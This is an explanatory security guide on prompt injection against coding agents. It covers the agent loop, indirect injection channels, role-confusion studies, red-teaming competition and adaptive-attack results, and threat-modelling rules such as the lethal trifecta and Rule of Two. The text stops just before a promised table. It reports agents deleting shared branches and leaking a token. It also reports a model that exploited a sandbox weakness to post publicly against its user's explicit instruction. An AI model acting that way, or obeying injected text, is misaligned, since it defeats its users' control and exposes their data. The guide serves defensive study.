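# Securing LLM agents that have shell, file-write or tool access when they read attacker-controlled text

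## What an agent with shell, file and tool access can do, and how text can redirect it

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command, changing a file or calling an outside service. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read a codebase, edit it, run its tests and produce a change for someone to merge. To do this, they have to read a lot of text, and strangers may have written much of it.

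Suppose a team maintains an open-source library and uses an agent to read public bug reports, find each fault in the code and write a patch. Anyone can file a bug report, so the reports are attacker-controlled text. This term covers any text the agent reads that someone the team doesn't trust could have written or altered, even if no attacker has done so. An agent that starts following instructions in that text instead of its user's request is a hijacked agent. How much harm it can then do depends on what the team has allowed it to do.

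### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which people often confuse. The harness is the program around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls (the model's requests to act) and applies permission rules. In Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model never acts on the machine directly, because the harness carries out or refuses each request.

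Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the cycle as OpenAI built it. For the bug-report agent it would go roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the local environment and the user's request, which is to fix the fault in a particular report.
2. The model generates a response, which is either a final answer or a tool call. Here it is a call to fetch the report.
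3. The harness runs the call and appends the output, the full text of the report, to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses its next step with the report now in front of it.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents gives a short example in which a user asks for the failing tests in one file to be fixed. In four passes through the loop, the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. The user did not name the commands or the second file. Larger tasks can chain dozens of tool calls.

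The third step matters most for security, because tool output goes into the same prompt as the user's request and stays there. Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a bug report that the agent read at the start is still present when the model picks its twentieth action. Anthropic's kit also returns tool output in the same message type that carries a person's typed input. When the prompt nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the session, and those could include a restriction the user set.

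### What a shell, file writes and tools each confer

A shell is the operating system's command line. The shell tool in Codex accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit, and the command can be any program the account may run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists build tools, package managers, system utilities and scripts, and adds, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An unrestricted shell therefore gives an agent most other kinds of access, since there are commands for reading files, writing them and contacting other machines.

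An agent that can write files but has no shell can still cause code to run on a build server or a colleague's laptop after its session has ended, because some files run later without anyone deciding to run them. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, lists install scripts inside package manifests, makefiles, container definitions, and the workflow files that define what a build server does with each proposed change. These run in trusted settings, often with more rights than the agent had. Writes to source code are often less dangerous than shell commands, because a colleague can read the change before it goes anywhere.

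Tools, in the narrower sense, are connections to services such as issue trackers, chat systems, cloud accounts and databases. Many are added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of plugging outside services into a harness. The Codex sandbox limits what a command can read, write and contact, but Bolin states that it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Remote actions are also hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind, but Anthropic points out that no such copy exists for a change to a remote database or a deployment. Similarly, if the bug-report agent posts a public comment, others can see it immediately.

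On a developer's machine, an agent normally gets its access from the developer, because a program started from someone's terminal runs under that person's account. When the program tries to open a file, the operating system checks what the account may do, not whether the request originated with the person, the model or a stranger's bug report. Harnesses add their own rules on top of the account's rights. Claude Code, for instance, asks before it accesses files outside the project. The account's rights typically cover saved logins, keys to other servers and every other project on the disk. OWASP concludes that a compromised agent running with full developer permissions does as much damage as a compromised developer workstation. Moving the agent to a build server changes what it can access but doesn't necessarily reduce it, since such servers often hold the whole organisation's deployment secrets.

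### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its author had no right to instruct the model. Injection is direct when the person typing to the model supplies the text, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its operator's rules. Direct injection matters less for a team's own coding agent, because the person typing is usually a colleague who already has the right to instruct it.

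Indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through material it reads while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate has no access to the system except through the CV it reads. For coding agents, OWASP lists many documents that can carry such instructions, including issue reports, review comments, README files, error messages, changelogs of third-party packages and web pages.

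Text can redirect an agent even when nobody intends an attack. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a date-formatting fault in an unfamiliar project. The agent opens the README and finds a line from the maintainers asking contributors to regenerate the documentation index before submitting anything. It regenerates the index, using the developer's account to carry out a third party's instruction. The developer, who never requested this, may be pleased or may wonder why forty unrelated files have changed.

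People usually want agents to follow the text in a project. An agent that ignored build instructions would be of little use, and teams now write instruction files for agents. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents as following these files closely, and cites experiments in which researchers made an instruction file conflict with the existing code and the agents followed the file. In one of the paper's own cases, an outdated line led the agent to make two more tool calls than it did with a corrected file, a 50% increase. Developers rely on this compliance, but it is difficult to limit it to text from authors the agent should trust.

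### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Harnesses already label each part of the prompt as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool, and developers train models to give these roles different weight. Labelling is an obvious remedy, but the labels are more text in the same stream. According to David C, the model has no separate category of instruction or data and only ever predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything so far.

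Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how much role labels affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same neutral web passages in each role's markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from those activations. Because the wording was identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The way a message was written affected the classifier's result more than its label did. Across four models, the classifier still gave the relabelled messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

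In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose with how strongly the text registered as a user's, from 2% where it registered least to 70% where it registered most.

This evidence comes from four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Leading commercial systems are thought to be larger, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Their results also show that training has some effect, since in a separate test ordinary injected commands succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time against all but one model. They attribute this to models having memorised what known attacks look like, which would explain why new forms of attack succeeded far more often in the same test. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Whether or not it is right, labels lower the chance that a model obeys the wrong text, but nobody has shown that they reduce it to zero.

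### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Security engineers tend to recognise this problem from SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's form input directly into a database command, a visitor can type SQL into the form and the database will run it. The database treats data as an instruction, just as in the CV example.

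Parameterised queries fix SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately as values to fill them. The database engine determines what the command is without using the values, so no value can become part of it. A language model processes instructions and data by the same route, so it can treat text anywhere in a prompt as an instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that engineers who rely on the analogy will look for a kind of fix that does not exist. He is equally wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase a request.

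He proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The bug-report agent fits this description closely. It reads reports from strangers and may be able to read the team's access tokens and change its code, which the strangers cannot do themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, writing with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar case in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gets payments approved, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted account took every step.

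In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) coded 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on the tool-execution layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. One person did all the coding, so the claim that all these attacks share one cause deserves some caution.

Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C claims that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that some risk therefore remains after every repair. If he is right, designers should focus on how much authority to give the deputy rather than on how to keep it from being confused. He suggests measuring the risk by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista,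 that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. By that rule, the bug-report agent should be able to do only about as much as a stranger could while that stranger's report is in its prompt.

### Mistakes, disobedience and hijacking

Agents can take harmful actions without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log. One agent deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a production database. Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but do more than the user would approve, from agents that misjudge what an action will affect. Both count here as honest mistakes, because the agent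 was trying to do the user's task and no outsider chose the action.

A model can also act against an explicit instruction without anyone prompting it to. When Anthropic published the auto mode design, it wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that disobeyed its user while pursuing its assigned task. Staff told the internal model, which was working on a public benchmark for training small language models, to post its results only to Slack, a chat service. The benchmark's instructions call for a public submission on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox that let it follow those instructions, and then followed them. This case resembles the README example, except that the user had prohibited the action. The benchmark contained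 no planted instructions.

An agent may send a token to an outside server because it was hijacked or for another reason, and a control that blocks the action works in either case. Anthropic makes this point, and it is a good reason to put controls on actions. But how strong the evidence for a control must be still depends on the cause. Willison separates accidental damage from prompt injection and worries more about prompt injection, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a control stops 95% of harmful actions. It then reduces harmful actions caused by honest mistakes by a factor of twenty, which many teams would gladly accept. But an attacker who can file twenty bug reports, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers learn from failed attempts.

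## Why to assume the agent will read an attacker's text

The twenty-report calculation assumes that an attacker's text enters the agent's context (all the input the model has when it picks its next step) and that the agent sometimes obeys it. A team usually has to decide whether to design for both before anyone has attacked its project. The cautious choice is to design the system as if both will happen at some point.

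Most bug reports are honest, and a small library may go years without receiving a hostile one. Models also don't obey most of the hostile text they read. Assuming that the agent will read an attacker's text is consistent with both facts, because it only rules out designs whose safety depends on hostile text never arriving and the model never obeying it.

The assumption that an agent will read an attacker's text rests on three premises: useful agents read text that others can write, models do not reliably separate data from instructions, and attackers adapt to defences. If an agent read only text written by its own team, it would encounter no hostile instructions. A model that could always tell data from instructions could read anything safely. If attackers never adapted, a team could measure its agent's failure rate once and rely on that figure. A team that can show one of these premises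 is false for its agent has good reason to relax the assumption.

### Text that strangers can write

The user gives the bug-report agent one report, but to fix the bug, the agent also reads a lot of text that the user didn't choose.

| Channel | Who can write there | Why the bug-report agent reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issues, comments and attachments | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site | The user asks it to |
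| Proposed changes and their descriptions | Any outside contributor | It checks whether someone has already fixed the fault |
| Code comments, configuration files and READMEs in the repository | Past contributors, or whoever has taken over one of their accounts | It searches the code for the cause |
| Source code, documentation and changelogs of dependencies (third-party libraries) | Their maintainers, and anyone whose changes the maintainers accept | It follows an error into a library |
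| Web pages, including sidebars and advertisements | The site's owner, its commenters and its advertisers | It looks up an error message |
| Error messages, logs and test output | Whoever supplied the input that the program was processing | It runs the reporter's sample file |
| Tool results and tool descriptions | The users of the connected service, or whoever runs it | It queries an issue tracker or chat system |

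Text also reaches the agent through plugins, instruction files and its memory of earlier sessions. Error messages are probably the easiest channel to overlook, because they come from the team's own program. But a program that rejects a malformed file often prints part of it, and the agent then reads the reporter's words in the test output.

There is some evidence, most of it thin, that attackers use these channels. *Your Agent Sandbox Is a Suggestion* (Crosley, 2026) reports that an attacker opened a GitHub issue and got malware into the next release of Cline, a coding agent. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog, but the case is very close to the running example. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows user forums, reported in August that a well-known website had served Claude Code an injected instruction, which the agent caught and refused. AI Now Institute's *Exploit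 Brief* describes a demonstration of an attack through a dependency, in which text in a library's source code hijacked coding agents while they were checking the library's security. None of these accounts gives a rate, so it is still unclear how often agents on ordinary projects read hostile text.

A team can narrow the channels through which an attacker's text reaches the agent, for example by cutting off web access and having a maintainer rewrite each report in their own words before the agent sees it. But the maintainer would then be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save, and the agent would still read dependencies. The assumption that the agent will read an attacker's text may fail for an agent that works offline on code the team wrote itself, but it holds for one whose job is to read what the public sends in.

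Hostile text is also harder to recognise in a bug report. A good report includes steps to reproduce the fault, and the user wants the agent to act on them. Even an ordinary report from a stranger therefore influences which commands the agent runs, so a hostile one need not contain anything that looks like an order.

### How often models obey

Models might obey the wrong text because they have difficulty with role labels. One of the larger public attempts to measure how often they do so was a competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company that organises attack tests on AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI companies took part in the work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

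Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task, such as reviewing a proposed code change or sorting email. The attacker could write one part of the outside data the agent was about to read, for example a code comment, a configuration file, the "message" field of a tool result, or the sidebar of a web page. An attack succeeded only if the agent performed a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

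Every model failed at least once, as CAISI also stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Attacks on coding agents succeeded less often (2.5%) than attacks on agents using other tools (4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because their coding scenarios, taken from real transcripts, resembled what the models saw in safety training.

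A team's own rates could be higher or lower than these, because the competition's setup raised the count in some ways and lowered it in others. Attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a stranger filing a bug report normally would not. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the one direct comparison in the paper suggests that reasoning helps. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The concealment rule lowered the count by excluding attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but told the user, although telling the user afterwards does not undo harm such as a stolen access token. With those attacks included, the agent carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly twice its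 headline rate, and in 1 to 3% of attempts against the more robust models.

For the second premise, the exact rate matters less than the fact that it was above zero for all 13 models. Successes also grew roughly in line with attempts. If the models had only a few weak spots that attackers soon used up, that growth should have levelled off.

### How attackers respond to defences

Defences added to a model can fail far more often than their published results suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025; also at USENIX Security 2026) is the best evidence of this. It tested twelve defences. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate detector in front of the model, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported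 attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% against most of them.

The gap comes from how people usually test. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks that somebody wrote earlier, often against other models. An adaptive test lets the attacker see what happened and try again. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the same systems gave very different results under the two methods:

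| Model, with no added defence except where noted | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt by how far to trust them | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, which its developers trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |

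The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but a program that could revise the attack's wording succeeded in 75% of cases. The defence lowered that rate to 47%, so even with it in place, a team that took the fixed attack's 0% as a guarantee of safety would have been badly wrong.

People did better than the search program. The program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while at least one person in a contest with more than 500 participants succeeded in every one. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it combines the results of many participants but counts only one run of the program.

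The search program could query the defended system up to 800 times and learn from each response. A real attacker cannot watch the team's agent at work, but can buy a subscription to the same coding agent and rehearse on it privately, and the failed attempts will never appear in the team's logs. This rehearsal is imperfect because the attacker does not know the team's settings or instruction files, but it is getting easier. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes coding assistants that read a defence's code, worked out its assumptions and wrote new attacks based on them, which raised success rates by up to 50 to 60%.

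This evidence shows what capable attackers can do, but not how many of them will target a particular library. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks could hardly ever succeed against such designs. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model to treat hostile text correctly, but are little evidence about defences that restrict what such text can affect.

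### The case that new models resist

The competition and the adaptive tests mostly used models from 2025, and newer ones appear to be much better. If they now refuse almost all of an attacker's instructions, the assumption may be out of date and no longer worth the trouble it causes. I think this is the best argument against the assumption, and real figures support it.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, tested current versions of Claude Code and Codex (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud.

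None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer decides whether each tool call may run. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often: 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also uses an automated reviewer, and 19.03% in its Full Access mode.

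The Claude results are impressive because the attacks almost never worked, even though Trajectory had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model from the same family. The same attacks were effective against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks can also transfer well between models. In the Gray Swan competition, those that beat the most robust model worked against the others 44 to 81% of the time. The differences between vendors suggest that resistance depends on how a company trains its models, so a team cannot assume that any new model will have it. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's general capability and its resistance.

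But tuning on another model also means nobody adapted these attacks to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The test is closer to the fixed-attack column for GPT-5 Mini than to the adaptive one, although Trajectory's attacks were probably much better than the benchmark's stock template. Trajectory also supplied its own browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Deployments that use those extensions might do better than the figures suggest, particularly for OpenAI, whose model did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

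Willison (2026) replied the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop malicious third-party packages. Later that month, two independent researchers reported getting untrusted code to run under Opus 5 in auto mode. They were Johann Rehberger, whose work Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, and the pseudonymous veganmosfet (2026), who wrote *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*. Rehberger's success rates of 60 to 80% come from sets of only five runs, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, so they are poor estimates of a general rate. Willison accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's case was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed a hostile instruction. A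 model that refused every such instruction could still do harm by misjudging the material around it.

### What zero successes can establish

Zero successes in 720 attempts rule out success rates above roughly 0.4% by the usual 95% standard, but are compatible with any rate below that. This assumes each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%.

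The attempts were probably not independent, however. The ten runs of each scenario gave the same model the same text, and a model that refuses once will tend to refuse again. If each set of ten runs counts as one observation, the sample size is 72, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4.1%. The right bound presumably lies between the two.

The Gray Swan figures are a reason to take the higher bound seriously. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, about seven scenarios should have had no successful attempts, but 24 had none. Uneven effort by the participants may explain part of the difference, but successes also seem to cluster, with some scenarios safe against nearly every attempt and others much weaker than average. A test with 72 scenarios could therefore miss a weak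 one.

Both bounds also apply only to the kinds of attack that Trajectory tested. No sample of fixed attacks, however large, can bound how well a new kind of attack would work.

The 0.09% figure is also uncertain, because it matches just two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three Claude models faced all 720. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that auto mode improved on the models' own resistance. The reviewer's effect is much clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

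### Low rates over many attempts

Putting the Trajectory rates into the twenty-report calculation gives these chances of at least one success, if the attempts are independent:

| Rate per attempt | Where it comes from | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% | Latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.42% | Upper bound from zero in 720 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
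| 5.83% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 19.03% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

The 59% is a rough estimate. With only two successes in 2,160 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to more than 95%. The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful here too. An attacker may need far fewer attempts if they revise the text after each failure, and may get nowhere if they repeat the same failed text a thousand times.

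The chance of a successful attack also depends on whether one counts attempts against a single team or against all targets. A thousand hostile reports on one small library would attract attention, but an attacker can spread them over a thousand projects, or place one text in a popular dependency that thousands of agents will read. At a success rate of 0.09% per attempt, a thousand attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of hijacking at least one agent. A single team whose agent reads ten hostile texts in a year has a less than 1% chance of being the victim.

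If the bug-report agent can only propose a patch that a colleague will read, a risk of 1% a year probably does not justify much further work. The same risk is hard to accept if the agent holds a token that can publish a release to every user of the library. The team can't do much about the number of hostile texts or the model's failure rate, but it can decide whether the agent holds the token.

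## Threat modelling: what a hijacked agent could reach

The release token is only one of many things the bug-report agent might be able to use, and a team that considers them one at a time will probably miss some. A threat model is a written account of what an attacker could do with a system and how. For an agent, the team assumes that an attacker has already hijacked it, then works out the agent's reach, which is everything it could read, change, run or send with the rights it holds. The team can do this without knowing how often the model obeys hostile text. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which covers the company's system for running agents in automated jobs, makes the same assumption that an attacker may take over a component and make it do anything its privileges allow.

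The method has six steps:

1. List everything the agent reads and who can write it.
2. List every action the agent can take, including indirect ones through a shell.
3. List the data and systems those actions touch.
4. Trace each path from hostile text, through an action, to a harm.
5. Rank the harms by how much damage they do and how far the team could reverse them.
6. Decide which paths to cut, then check what is left.

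OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, covers much of the same ground and adds two useful measures. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the team's controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that can ship a change has a much larger maximum completed effect than one that can only propose it, even if both read the same files and run the same tests.

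### The example agent and its account

The bug-report agent reads public reports, runs the library's tests in a shell and opens pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can merge. A maintainer starts it from a terminal on her laptop, so it runs with all of her account's permissions. Suppose this account holds a login that can write to the library's repository, the token used to publish releases, keys to a few servers and some of her employer's private code. The laptop can contact any address on the internet.

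A bug-fixing agent can inherit access to a release token because the token is already on the laptop, without anyone deciding that the agent needs it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) calls this inherited authority "ambient" and contrasts it with a design principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, under which a program has no access until someone grants it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance that contains the procurement case, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The risk depends on what the agent can reach, so the seemingly low-risk task of fixing bugs in a public library is risky for this agent, which can publish software to every user of the library.

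### Listing inputs, actions and assets

The list of inputs can start with the seven channels in the earlier table. For each channel, the team should ask who can get text into it, which may include people without permission to write there. For example, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) includes a team's shared folder of agent files among the things an attacker can influence, because an outsider can propose a change and someone may merge it.

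Text from a trusted colleague is easy to misclassify. If a colleague pastes a user's complaint into an internal ticket, a filter that checks only the ticket's author will let the complaint through, even though a stranger wrote it.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a similar case in an agent's long-term memory. The system limited how far a low-trust source could change the agent's beliefs. This limit always blocked a false claim from the web that a project had moved to another database, but the same claim succeeded every time when it came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. It failed again when the content kept the trust level of its original source, though the paper leaves tracking origins to future work. The limit also blocked a correct update from a low-trust source. All-or-nothing results from a controlled test give little idea of rates in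 practice, but the same weakness affects any team that filters text by author. In the list of inputs, the colleague's ticket should have the trust level of the least trusted person it quotes.

The names of an agent's tools are a poor guide to the actions it could take if hijacked, because they can describe its job accurately but leave out most of what its permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both, because its permissions cover both.

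A shell can run too many commands to list, so it is easier to list their effects. *AgentSpy* (2026), a system that records the requests an agent's programs make to the operating system, checks for four kinds:

- reading credentials and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining extra privileges
- contacting untrusted internet addresses

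The paper also separates three kinds of harm: data theft, unauthorised change or destruction, and service disruption. Checking each asset against all three is worthwhile for an open-source library, because a team that considers only theft may conclude that it has little to protect. The source code is already public, but a hostile change to it could reach every user.

### The lethal trifecta

Tracing paths usually takes the longest because, as Chu points out, actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. Two well-known rules of thumb help a team find the worst combinations quickly.

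Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

An attacker can steal data through a hijacked agent only if the agent can access that data, the attacker can instruct the agent, and the attacker can receive the result. The result can leave through any external communication, which Willison takes to include any web request, even one that only loads an image, and a link that the agent shows the user to click.

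A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's blog post, describes a similar case that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026 under the name GitLost. In that case, an agent that read public issues could also read private repositories and post public comments. Willison says vendors fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. A team that combines tools from several sources has no vendor to fix the combination.

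The lethal trifecta describes what an agent can reach, which stays the same even when its model refuses nearly every hostile instruction. For that reason, "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been an inaccurate title for Anthropic's post on the Trajectory Labs results for auto mode, though Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, suggested it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. A hijacked agent that deletes a database or merges hostile code may not send any private data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to such cases. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

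- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering anything that persists, such as a file, a record or a setting. A new session starts with a fresh context, so hostile text from the previous one is gone. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule is modelled on a 2019 Chromium browser guideline. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, that guideline tells programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

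Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, run without access to the real inbox, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each version gives up something users might want. Meta's example of a coding agent gives up untrustworthy inputs by filtering everything it reads by author, and the filter would have to trace quoted text back to its original author. The bug-report agent cannot give up untrustworthy inputs and still do most of its job.

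A harder case is an agent that reads hostile text and can change systems but holds no secrets. Suppose the bug-report agent has no private data or credentials, and a separate service writes its changes straight to the library's main branch. If hijacked, the agent could put hostile code into the next release. The trifecta is incomplete because there is nothing private to steal. The Rule of Two also seems to allow the design, since the agent has only two of the three properties, untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state.

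Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) praised the rule overall but objected to this part of it. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changes of state "safe", and he pointed out that this pair can do harm even without sensitive data. He added that making an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private, so an agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but "not with any systems that matter". Meta also changed the diagram's labels from "safe" to "lower risk".

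Ayzenberg's clarification gives the right answer in the hard case. The main branch is clearly an important system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. But the ability to change an important system now counts as both [B] and [C], so the rule can no longer be applied simply by counting properties. In effect, without a reliable check, an agent that reads hostile text must not change an important system, and it must not hold private data while it has any way to pass that data on.

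Someone still has to judge which systems matter, and it is easy to get this wrong. Meta's diagram explains [B] with examples such as private user data, company secrets and production settings, which could lead a team to look only for things it wants to keep secret. A public issue tracker holds no secrets, but a hijacked agent could post a comment there in the project's name that sends users to a malicious download.

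The two rules give these results for three versions of the bug-report agent:

| What the agent can do besides read public reports | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Harm still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read private code and post public comments | Complete | Three properties | Theft of the code |
| Write to the main branch, with no private data | Incomplete | Two if [B] means secrets, three on Ayzenberg's reading | Hostile code in the library |
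| Read private code and report only to its user | Incomplete | Two properties | A false report that misleads the user |

Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires. It accepts that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail. The rule also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent might browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This stops the agent from leaking internal data, but the web pages are still in its context, so a hijacked agent could damage those systems unless it has also lost the right to change them.

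### Why a shell with network access usually supplies everything

An unrestricted shell with open network access usually gives an agent every element of both rules. On the maintainer's laptop, commands can read her saved logins and her employer's code, which are private data. Even if the agent has no browsing tool, commands can download web pages and packages, which are untrusted content. They can also send data to any server, change files and use her logins to change remote systems.

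Removing individual tools does little to limit what a hijacked agent can do while it still has a shell. If the team removes the agent's tool for posting comments, the agent can still post them by running a shell command that uses the maintainer's login. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outgoing network access can bypass higher-level controls.

The same is often true of a build server. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an automated job on GitHub shares one trust domain by default, so a hijacked agent in that job can interfere with MCP servers, read authentication secrets and contact arbitrary hosts.

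The exception is a shell on a machine with nothing worth taking or changing. If a disposable machine holds only a copy of the public library, a hijacked agent can run any command there but will find no private data or useful credentials. It could still attack other people's systems over the network, and the patch it writes could do harm after leaving the machine.

### Tracing the paths

The table below lists the main paths for the bug-report agent as the maintainer first started it, before the team has added any controls.

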